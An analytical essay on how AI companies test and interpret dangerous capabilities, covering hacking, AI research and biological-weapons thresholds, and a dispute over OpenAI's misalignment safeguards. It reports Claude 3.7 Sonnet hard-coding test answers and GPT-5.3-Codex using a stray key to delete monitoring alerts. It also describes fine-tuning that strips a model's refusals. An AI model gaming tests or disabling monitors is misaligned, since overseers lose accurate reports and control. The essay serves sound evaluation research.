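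METR also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, an automated news summary, describes the model's performance on some RE-Bench tasks as comparable to that of human experts when it had enough time. That sounds very different from "well below human performance", but the summary doesn't give the score or name the tasks, so it adds only a little weight to the numerical comparison.

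### One attempt or several

The clearest example of a score rising because attempts were counted differently comes from Google DeepMind. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing one attempt. Stein-Perlman reports that it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score had been a simple success rate and the attempts independent, eight attempts would have been enough for that rise, since 1 − 0.85^8 is about 0.73.

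The right number depends on how people would use the model. In AI research, it is often easy to measure whether a program runs faster or a small model trains better, so a researcher can run eight attempts and keep the best. The more realistic figure for such work is 0.72. If a person had to spend a day checking each attempt, 0.15 would be closer.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its earlier plan to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It had chosen that standard because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily to succeed far more often, reasoning that Stein-Perlman quotes with approval. By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company was scoring software and research tasks by average performance on a single attempt.

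For one test, Anthropic ran the model 20 times on 42 real software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour. The model solved an average of 9.65 problems per run, or 23%, against a trigger of 50%. This average is a good estimate of how the model does with one attempt at each problem, but it doesn't show how many problems the model would solve with ten attempts at each.

With ten tries at each problem, the model's score would have stayed at 23% if it always solved the same problems, and risen to about 93% if it had an equal chance on every problem. The 50% trigger lies well inside that range, and Anthropic gave no results for individual problems, so an outsider can't tell whether the model would have reached it. An earlier Anthropic test also set the bar at half of its tasks, but allowed ten tries at each. The two tests used different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable,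 but keeping the same percentage while dropping the extra tries makes a bar much harder to reach.

Another test in the same report came closer to its threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file, and Anthropic would stop treating the result as ruling out the capability of concern if 20% of trials succeeded. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials (13%), two short of the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time, so luck could easily have decided the result. At 13% per try, a model has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which would have counted as a pass under the older rule. Anthropic acknowledged that the score was close to the threshold.

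A serious argument for using the average is that Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and someone who gets a task right one time in eight can't replace an employee. The older rule was meant to show how soon the model might become reliable. Whether a 13% success rate is reassuring therefore depends on how quickly a little more training or a better scaffold would raise it. Thorough elicitation would test this by trying such improvements.

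A score can also depend on when the tester measures it. On one of Anthropic's own optimisation tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a training program seven times faster, beating the human baseline of a fourfold speedup. It then kept working, broke some of the program's tests, and hard-coded the expected answers to pass them. The final version was slower than the earlier one. A tester who graded only the final version would have missed the sevenfold gain, which a user could have kept by saving the work along the way. For its charts of this kind of task, Anthropic used the model's best speed from each run.

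### How far the scores can be compared

| Test and model | Lower score | Higher score | What differed | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% (Meta) | 100% (Glazunov and Brand) | Reasoning, tools, up to ten attempts | Well: same tests and model |
| Program crashes, GPT-4 Turbo | 16% (Meta) | 76% (Glazunov and Brand) | Error detection, tools, 20 attempts | Partly: many programs had an easy shortcut |
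| Four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Infrastructure, and perhaps prompts, tools or counting | Poorly: the cause is unknown |
| AI research test, Google DeepMind | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | Several attempts instead of one | Well, but only as a measure of counting |

Measuring an elicitation gap requires testing one model under two set-ups, so this list excludes low scores that only a different model later beat. For example, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model solved 24 of 81 tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of beginner-level hacking puzzles. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) later described the same puzzles as saturated. The later results came from newer models, so better elicitation and better models both contributed, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

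### Stein-Perlman's critique and the replies

Most of these examples became widely known through Stein-Perlman's June 2025 critique. He objected to how companies interpreted their results, especially in biology, and also argued that their tests drew out too little of what the models could do. He called his examples "cherry-picked" because companies published too little for a systematic analysis. He still concluded that models' reported abilities were in general substantially weaker than their true ones, and sometimes massively weaker.

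The examples support a weaker claim, that a company's score can be far too low and that readers usually have no way to notice. They can't show how far off the typical score was, because he picked them for being bad. He also admitted that some of the elicitation he could see was good. His most striking number, Meta's 5%, was a score for a competitor's model.

Stein-Perlman asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. He recognised that better elicitation and real accountability would be a greater burden. In a reply to the post, Nick Laing asked why any company would do this voluntarily. He compared the companies' reports to those of failing businesses, which admit nothing damaging until just before they collapse, and saw them mainly as a way to look concerned about safety. But he thought outsiders could limit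 the dishonesty by testing the public models themselves. Project Zero was able to check Meta's work this way within two months because Meta had published its tests. Outsiders can't do the same with a company's private biology questions or internal research tasks.

Another commenter gave a reason to worry less about elicitation. Most tests are short and self-contained, while real work can require remembering months of decisions about a large project, so a model may do well on a test and still be of little practical use. A company can therefore reasonably require a very high score before it becomes alarmed. On this view, tests exaggerate ability and weak elicitation understates it, so the errors partly cancel. Glazunov and Brand's remarks about the difference between puzzles and real security research lend this view some support. But nobody has measured both errors on the same test, and there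 is no reason to expect them to be the same size. A company that requires a very high score also needs to know whether its model can reach it.

Stein-Perlman wasn't sure how much any of this mattered. He thought good tests were better than none, but he didn't expect the results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or training decisions. If he was right, poor elicitation is more likely to come from a lack of interest than from a wish to avoid safeguards. But Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 is some evidence that results did matter, at least at one company and for one kind of threat.

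### Did thresholds cause the gaps?

In most of these cases, the company gained little or nothing from a low score. Meta could not avoid any safeguards by underrating OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the same method also gave low scores to Meta's own models. Google DeepMind replaced its low score with a higher one. Anthropic's staff thought that its 2024 models were far from every threshold. A company has little reason to hold back on a test that its model would fail anyway, so these gaps are better explained by haste, inexperience and a lack of good scaffolds. Under-elicitation was evidently easy and common before companies could make much money from it. This is not evidence that thresholds caused it, but it does mean that a company with a motive could easily have obtained a low score and given an innocent explanation for it.

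A more direct test is to compare how one company treated different threats at the same time. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had two thresholds that would require stronger safeguards, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for autonomous AI research. It had none for hacking. If the company was weakening its tests to avoid safeguards, its hacking tests should have been thorough and the others weak.

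Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking ability generously. It allowed up to 30 attempts at most challenges, supplied professional hacking tools and also tested a version of the model without its safety training. For research tasks, which, unlike hacking, had a threshold, it mostly averaged the scores of single attempts. That difference fits the incentive to under-elicit, but the biology tests don't. Anthropic thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards because of weapons risks, so a low score in biology would have helped it most. Yet in biology it picked the best of several answers, gave the model extended time to think, and used a version without refusals when it had one. It ran one biology test without search or specialist software, but it declared that test saturated and stopped using it to rule out dangerous capabilities.

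The difference between hacking and research could also have an innocent cause, since a hacker can fail many more times than an employer would accept from a researcher. One report from one company isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

Anthropic marketed the same model with its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the larger set of software problems from which the company took its 42 hard ones. At launch, according to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a secondary technical summary, Anthropic reported 63.7% on nearly the full set with a plain set-up and 70.3% when it spent more computing power on parallel attempts and ranked the results. For the safety test, it reported only the average of single attempts. One would expect this difference if a company tries harder when a high score helps it.

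Running the safety test without the extra computing power probably didn't affect the outcome. The extra power added 6.6 points to the sales benchmark score, and the same gain would raise the safety score from 23% to about 30%, still well short of 50%. The gain could be larger on harder problems, where there is more room to improve. Anthropic had already run the stronger set-up on nearly the full set, which must have included most of the 42 hard problems, so it could have reported the model's results on those.

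### Comparisons from 2026

Anthropic had improved its methods by the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it was using the reasoning prompts and repeated answers that some of its 2024 tests had lacked. In its February 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic listed the hard software problems and an internal suite of research tasks, such as training a language model and writing a compiler, among its tests of AI research ability. It didn't list RE-Bench, so outsiders can't use that report to check whether Anthropic closed the gap with METR, as it had said it hoped to.

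Benchmarks used to sell models still show how much a set-up can add to a score. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives 74.01% for the best single-agent configuration and 82.07% for several agents working together. These figures are slightly lower than those first reported. Anthropic revised them in March after a better cheating detector found 9 solutions in one set-up and 11 in the other that the model had reached by unintended means. A company that rechecks and lowers a flattering score on a sales benchmark also has the skills to look for faults behind a low safety score.

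Independent testers also get different numbers when they change their methods. In January 2026, METR added tasks and moved to new testing infrastructure for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 rose about 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. METR has no safeguards to pay for, so this change shows that some disagreement between testers is normal. A difference of this size can't explain a score that more than doubles, as Sonnet 3.6's did on RE-Bench.

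For some threats, developers now have much less to gain from a low test score. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having the relevant chemical and biological capabilities, and released it with the same protections against misuse as Claude Opus 5. Because Anthropic had already built those protections, a score just below the threshold would have saved the company little.

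## Biological weapons thresholds, 2025 to 2026

The first threshold safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI applied to a released model were for biological weapons. Both companies had set nearly the same threshold, a model that could meaningfully help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI calls this level High, and at Anthropic it triggers the ASL-3 safeguards. In the spring and summer of 2025, the two companies and Google ruled out this capability for three well-known models but did not rule it out for three others.

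### Three rule-outs

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the report OpenAI published with the model, gives results from four biology tests. In one, the model had to find and fix errors in laboratory protocols. The strongest version of o3, which had web access and no refusals, beat the median of 19 PhD scientists (42%) but not their consensus score (54%). On questions about know-how that is hard to find in print, o3 beat the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%) but not their consensus (80%). It also beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting. The last test covered five stages of making a biological weapon, and OpenAI noted that it was close to saturation.

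OpenAI concluded that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered this risk limited because experts already have most of the expertise needed. It wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and would probably cross that threshold soon. o3 therefore stayed below High, and OpenAI did not have to write the safeguards report that its framework requires at that level, though it still added what it called significant mitigations.

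Stein-Perlman thought these results looked more like evidence for the capability than against it. He slightly overstated the results when he wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the tests, since most versions fell short of the median scientist on protocols. But OpenAI never explained how it drew a conclusion about novices from comparisons with experts, and none of the four tests measured what a novice could do with the model's help. The company also described its scores as a lower bound, so a model that scored on the cusp of the threshold may already have crossed it. OpenAI left no visible safety buffer for that possibility.

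Google DeepMind published less evidence for its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages. According to Stein-Perlman, the company reported scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison, and mentioned open-ended testing by experts without sharing the results. He couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if it was stronger.

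Multiple-choice tests were a poor basis for that conclusion. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, compared companies' biology testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on these sets is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous. By mid-2025, models were beating human experts on most of the public sets. Such tests don't measure whether a person makes progress through the stages of a project, which only the unpublished expert probing could have assessed.

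Claude Sonnet 4 is the most informative case, because Anthropic published far more about it and tested it alongside the larger Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic did not clear. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divided each model's score by the internet-only score to get its "uplift".

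| Test | Anthropic's stated limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant extra risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Concern if better than experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Sonnet 4 scored between the two thresholds on both virology tasks, a range where Anthropic's own rules call for further evaluation. Anthropic wrote only that the model was below the "rule-in threshold", which is true but does not rule out dangerous capability. It also had evidence from biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte, who questioned the models for three days and found that Sonnet 4 had improved too little to increase harm. The planning trial supported the same conclusion, but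 it used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released. The company planned more testing and did not expect it to change the decision.

Stein-Perlman called the table's limits for the planning trial and the knowledge questions "absurd". Ho and Berg point out that the planning trial's upper limit is five times the control group's 25%, or 125%, so no model could reach it if scores stop at 100%. A model could reach the lower limit of 70%, so the flaw affects Anthropic's ability to show that a model is dangerous more than its ability to rule that out. The weakness of the knowledge questions is that a model Anthropic cleared and one it didn't got the same score, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had done slightly better than either. Anthropic itself considered the human grading unreliable.

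Stein-Perlman also objected to Anthropic's repeated comparisons of its two new models, because Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous even though it was clearly weaker than Opus 4. He also noticed that Anthropic had retired a biology test as saturated after Claude Sonnet 3.7, then used it again for the Claude 4 models without comment.

### Opus 4 and the cost of caution

Anthropic could have used the planning trial to justify avoiding safeguards for Opus 4. The model's uplift was 2.53, below the company's limit of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic instead judged the result too close to the limit to rule the capability out. That was sensible with groups this small, because the same performance from Opus 4 would have reached the limit if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. For Sonnet 4 to reach it, the control average would have had to be 15%.

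Opus 4 had also passed the upper limit on one virology task, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. So on 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It stated in *Activating ASL-3 protections* that it had not determined whether the model needed them, and it reserved the right to remove them if further tests were reassuring.

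Anthropic made much of the decision before the tests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) recounts that after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company resolved to protect its next most advanced model whether or not it had found this necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, with time to fix their faults. Anthropic had already done much of the work when the results for Opus 4 came in, so a low score would have saved it less. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how a company acts when an ambiguous result would require it to do all of that work. But Anthropic chose to start early, which a company bent on avoiding safeguards would be unlikely to do.

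Anthropic has not published a total cost. The filters on requests and answers, called classifiers, are AI models that add what the company calls "moderate" computing costs. They sometimes block legitimate scientists, so Anthropic also had to build a way to vet and exempt customers. It also put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In its policy, Anthropic estimates that the security standard takes 5 to 10% of all employees.

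The classifiers also required coordination among many teams with different managers and priorities, as Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Staff had to fit the classifiers into production systems, keep those systems fast and cheap, handle complaints, decide on exemption requests and get the cloud companies that resell Claude to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, but he is unsure that the result was worth the effort. If a senior insider who supports the policy has that doubt, a less committed company might well prefer to treat a borderline score as below the threshold.

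Once the classifiers existed, Anthropic could have used them on Sonnet 4 too. But covering each additional model would have added computing costs and annoyed some customers, which gave Anthropic some reason to cover only one. There is still good evidence that Sonnet 4 was weaker, so these drawbacks may have played no part in the decision to leave it out.

Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating the safeguards, mainly because the available tests were inconclusive. They raised two objections that those tests barely addressed: making a weapon requires manual skill learned in the laboratory, and it requires facilities and equipment that are hard to acquire unnoticed. They also considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4, but no one outside OpenAI could say how it would have performed in Anthropic's planning trial. If one company activates safeguards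 and another does not for a similar model, the reason may be a difference in the models, the tests or the companies' caution.

### A narrower security standard

A company can also make a threshold less burdensome to cross by changing the safeguards it requires. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights from theft.

The new version changed a footnote about insiders. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force since March, Anthropic had promised controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the new version, it promises controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from employees who have no access to the systems that process model weights. It excludes anyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.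 Anthropic described the change as a minor revision in its public log.

Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat comes from many people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. It added that automated AI research, the other capability requiring this standard, is dangerous mainly because a model could sabotage the company from inside.

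The first argument is reasonable if the thief keeps the model, but not if they sell or publish it. The new footnote also omits how many employees can request access. If most technical staff can, the exclusion is large. The standard still covers organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. It is unclear how a company could be well protected against them without also being protected against misuse of that account.

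Anthropic may have changed the old standard because it did not meet it, but the published documents don't establish this. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought Anthropic was aiming to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available, while others thought it was aiming lower. On his account, the edit cleared up this confusion, though it did so by making the standard less demanding just before it first applied. Even after the edit, the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that "insiders" can only sensibly mean Anthropic's own staff, so the company still has to guard against employees of Amazon and Google, whose data centres run its models.

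In the earlier inequality, the edit lowered K, the cost of crossing, and left the test results unchanged. This was better for the public than saving the same money by running weaker tests on Opus 4, which outsiders might never have discovered. Anthropic published both versions with a list of changes, and critics found the difference within days.

### OpenAI and Google

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, the company described bringing in biology experts to attack its safeguards and planning laboratory studies of how much novices could achieve on harmless stand-in tasks. It was putting protections in place without waiting for those studies.

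On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3 that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said OpenAI would treat the model as High in biology and apply the matching safeguards, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI had also lacked definitive evidence in April, when it put o3 below the threshold. ChatGPT agent had better tools than o3, and OpenAI had spent the three months between the releases preparing its safeguards.

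In August, Google reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model had enough technical knowledge, in some weapons scenarios, to reach the early-warning level for Google's first threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Deep Think builds on Gemini 2.5 Pro and works through several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. Google sets the early-warning level below the threshold as a safety buffer. The finding warranted closer evaluation and extra precautions, but Google did not conclude that the model had the dangerous capability.

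Like Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, these findings don't fit simple evasion. Their timing does fit a milder version of the incentive, in which a company is slow to find a capability until it is ready for the safeguards that would follow. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to rule the capability out only once they had safeguards to apply. But a responsible company that expected to reach the threshold would also prepare safeguards before activating them, and models were improving from month to month. Distinguishing between these explanations would require retesting the April 2025 version of o3 with the tools that ChatGPT agent had in July.

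The flagged models were close relatives of the cleared ones. OpenAI added tools and further training to the o3 family, and Google gave Gemini more reasoning and further training. Tools and extra reasoning are also standard elicitation methods, so a thorough tester in the spring might have been able to elicit some of the capability that worried the companies in the summer, though no published result shows how much.

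### An open model, tested as an attacker would use it

OpenAI's strongest conclusion that a model lacked High capability in biology came on 5 August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss. It had more at stake than with any earlier model, because a finding of High would probably have meant not releasing the weights. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can't monitor its use, block requests or take it back.

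In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the larger version of gpt-oss by modifying it as they thought a skilled and well-funded attacker would. They first trained away its refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Then they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to make the model better at them, giving it access to a web browser. They gave a second copy similar training in hacking.

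Wallace and colleagues compared the maliciously trained gpt-oss with o3 and with the best open models of the time, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. In biology, it did worse than o3 but slightly better than the other open models, which had not had such training. They therefore concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological capability already available to everyone. OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before release. According to the gpt-oss model card, the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on fixing failed protocols, built a new test that the model could not have seen, and replaced an outdated virology test.

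This is much better elicitation than any demonstrated in the spring rule-outs. OpenAI went beyond testing a version without refusals by training the model for the dangerous task itself, and outsiders had a chance to object while the company could still make changes. OpenAI also had an unusually good reason to be thorough, because anyone with enough computing power could repeat the fine-tuning on the released weights. That made the chance of exposure, q, far higher than for a model that stays on the company's servers.

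The comparison with o3 is the weak point. Scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 was below High. OpenAI had described o3's family as on the cusp and never said what result would have put it over the threshold. The comparison with other open models doesn't depend on o3, but it measures how much danger the release adds, not whether gpt-oss is below High. Even if each developer adds only a little to what is already available, the total can rise substantially.

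### The trial with 153 novices

All of these decisions relied on written tests and expert opinion. The first large test of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work ran from June to August 2025, so it used models of the same generation as those in the decisions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic material.

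AI made no statistically significant difference to the main result. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

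So the models of mid-2025 probably did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. As with Meta's hacking tests, the spring rule-outs by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may have been correct, but the companies' evidence did not show that they were.

The trial is much less useful for ruling out a moderate effect. Only nine participants finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The trial was also short, whereas Anthropic's threshold assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year. Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory studies could understate the danger by giving people too little time and motivation. They had also warned that such studies could overstate it, because providing a laboratory removes an obstacle that a real attacker would face. The novices' prompting skill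 also limited how much capability they elicited from the models, and people are likely to get better at prompting.

The trial is relevant to precautionary activation mainly because it shows how long it takes to become certain about a risk. Its results came out about nine months after Anthropic activated its safeguards. In the month of the results, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort to find out. A company that waited for proof would have sold several generations of models without the safeguards in the meantime. Acting on suspicion, as Anthropic did, may mean paying for years to prevent something that was never likely, and that expense appears in a company's accounts, unlike the risk created by waiting.

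A company that wants to drop its safeguards could also use a null result like this one to justify doing so. Small, short trials tend to find no significant effect even when one exists, so a developer could run one, report it honestly and claim that it rules out the dangerous capability. Anthropic did not do this, and was still applying ASL-3-type protections to new models in the autumn of 2026.

### The higher threshold in late 2026

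Anthropic no longer disputes that its best models cross the lower threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), it treated the model as able to give such help. The open question is now whether its models cross a higher threshold, for help with novel weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

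Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 show why the doubt is hard to dismiss. Testers can't ask a model to design a new weapon and then build it to see whether it works, so they use harmless substitutes. On one such test, a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer safe organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, and scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That is a fair argument if the attacker has no expert to consult, but the higher threshold at the time was about helping state programmes, which employ experts. Anthropic declined to treat the test as a strong rule-out because it did not know what score would be worrying, and it warned that gradual gains could hide the crossing of an important line.

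Another set of six tasks covered the computational side of studying and modifying pathogens. Opus 4 stayed clearly below the lower limit on four of them, but many of its answers on the other two were above it. Anthropic partly discounted high scores on these tests because models could sometimes find the answer in the scientific literature without working it out. The correction was legitimate, since a test of novelty should exclude answers that already exist. But it was one-sided, because Anthropic did not describe an equally careful search for faults that could have caused the low scores.

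The consequences of crossing this higher threshold have changed too. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that crossing it would require protection against theft by governments, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years without pausing development or restricting models so tightly that it would amount to a pause. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and withdrawn its commitment to pause, so it probably had less to lose from an unfavourable finding on Mythos 5.2 than a year earlier.

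## The dispute over safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long programming tasks. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so the dispute was over which safeguards that level required rather than, as in the arguments over biology, whether the model had reached a threshold. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. The group claimed that this also broke SB 53, a California law that obliges large AI developers to follow their own published frameworks.

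### What OpenAI declared

OpenAI defines a model with High cybersecurity capability as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass all three of the company's automated tests for that level. One test used professional hacking puzzles, another used real flaws in web applications, and the third, Cyber Range, required the model to break into simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI allowed 16 attempts at each scenario and counted a single success as a pass, which is a generous measure of hacking ability.

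In OpenAI's view, a model had to pass all three tests to be rated High, but passing them did not prove that it was High. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out, so this was another precautionary activation. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required identity checks for customers who often used the riskier hacking features. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to people building cyber defences.

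These measures protect against people misusing the model, but The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

### Two readings of one table

OpenAI sets out its thresholds in a table with columns for the capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", which means wide use inside OpenAI, and contains no other condition. The risk column, however, describes models that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring and so weaken its control over every other risk, but only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability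 to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

According to the Midas Project, every model that is High in cybersecurity needs the misalignment safeguards before OpenAI uses it widely. OpenAI interprets the condition in the risk column as also limiting the safeguards column, so a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

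OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards. Under the framework, staff are supposed to work out how a harm could happen and then choose safeguards against it, and a model that soon loses track of its task without human help is unlikely to escape or run a campaign of sabotage. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, gives this reading some support. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High in any category. Other entries in the table describe how to respond once OpenAI has found the capability, so this one may apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

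But if the second table already covers every High model with long-range autonomy, OpenAI had little reason to add a separate requirement for cybersecurity, and it added none for biology. The drafters could also have put another condition in the safeguards column, where they limited the requirement to large-scale internal deployment.

At least one outsider had read the table the stricter way long before the dispute. In April 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards for internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, without mentioning autonomy, but added the word "probably". The stricter reading fits the text better, but the "probably" slightly supports OpenAI because it shows that a reader with no release to defend also had some doubt.

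An appendix to the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims that can satisfy the misalignment requirement, so OpenAI could have accepted the Midas Project's stricter reading and still complied by showing that the model couldn't act autonomously. The two readings differ mainly when the evidence is unclear. The stricter one requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy or protect against it some other way, while OpenAI's own reading lets it go ahead until it finds that the model has autonomy.

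### How OpenAI judged autonomy

The evidence was unclear. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled cutoff, and had to rely on proxies. It named one, TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. The system card gives neither the model's score nor the score that would have changed OpenAI's conclusion. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

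Irregular, an outside security company, provided some of the best evidence for OpenAI's position. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack in several stages. The model often found a plausible way in, but it lost track of its plan in later stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. In a separate set of challenges, Irregular sometimes had to restart the model because it had given up or had asked for hints against instructions. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes deceiving people when an attack requires it.

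Other results in the system card suggest more autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". One scenario required sustained trial and error to control a compromised computer over an unreliable connection, and the model was the first from OpenAI to do this reliably. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours of analysis. However, its experts were using the model to look for new flaws, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card how much they guided it.

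Another scenario came close to the risk described in the framework. The model set off so many alarms in a simulated network that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the alarm system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI hadn't meant to leave the key there. It removed the key and recorded the scenario as a failure, but the model kept trying similar methods. The scenario shows that the model could find and exploit a weakness in monitoring without anyone pointing it out, but it isn't evidence of misalignment, because OpenAI had told the model to attack the network.

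These results make it reasonable to doubt that the model had long-range autonomy, but they don't rule it out, and the model's zero on CyScenarioBench is only a lower bound on its ability. OpenAI assumed that the model was High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same standard to long-range autonomy, which it assumed the model lacked because it had no evidence to the contrary.

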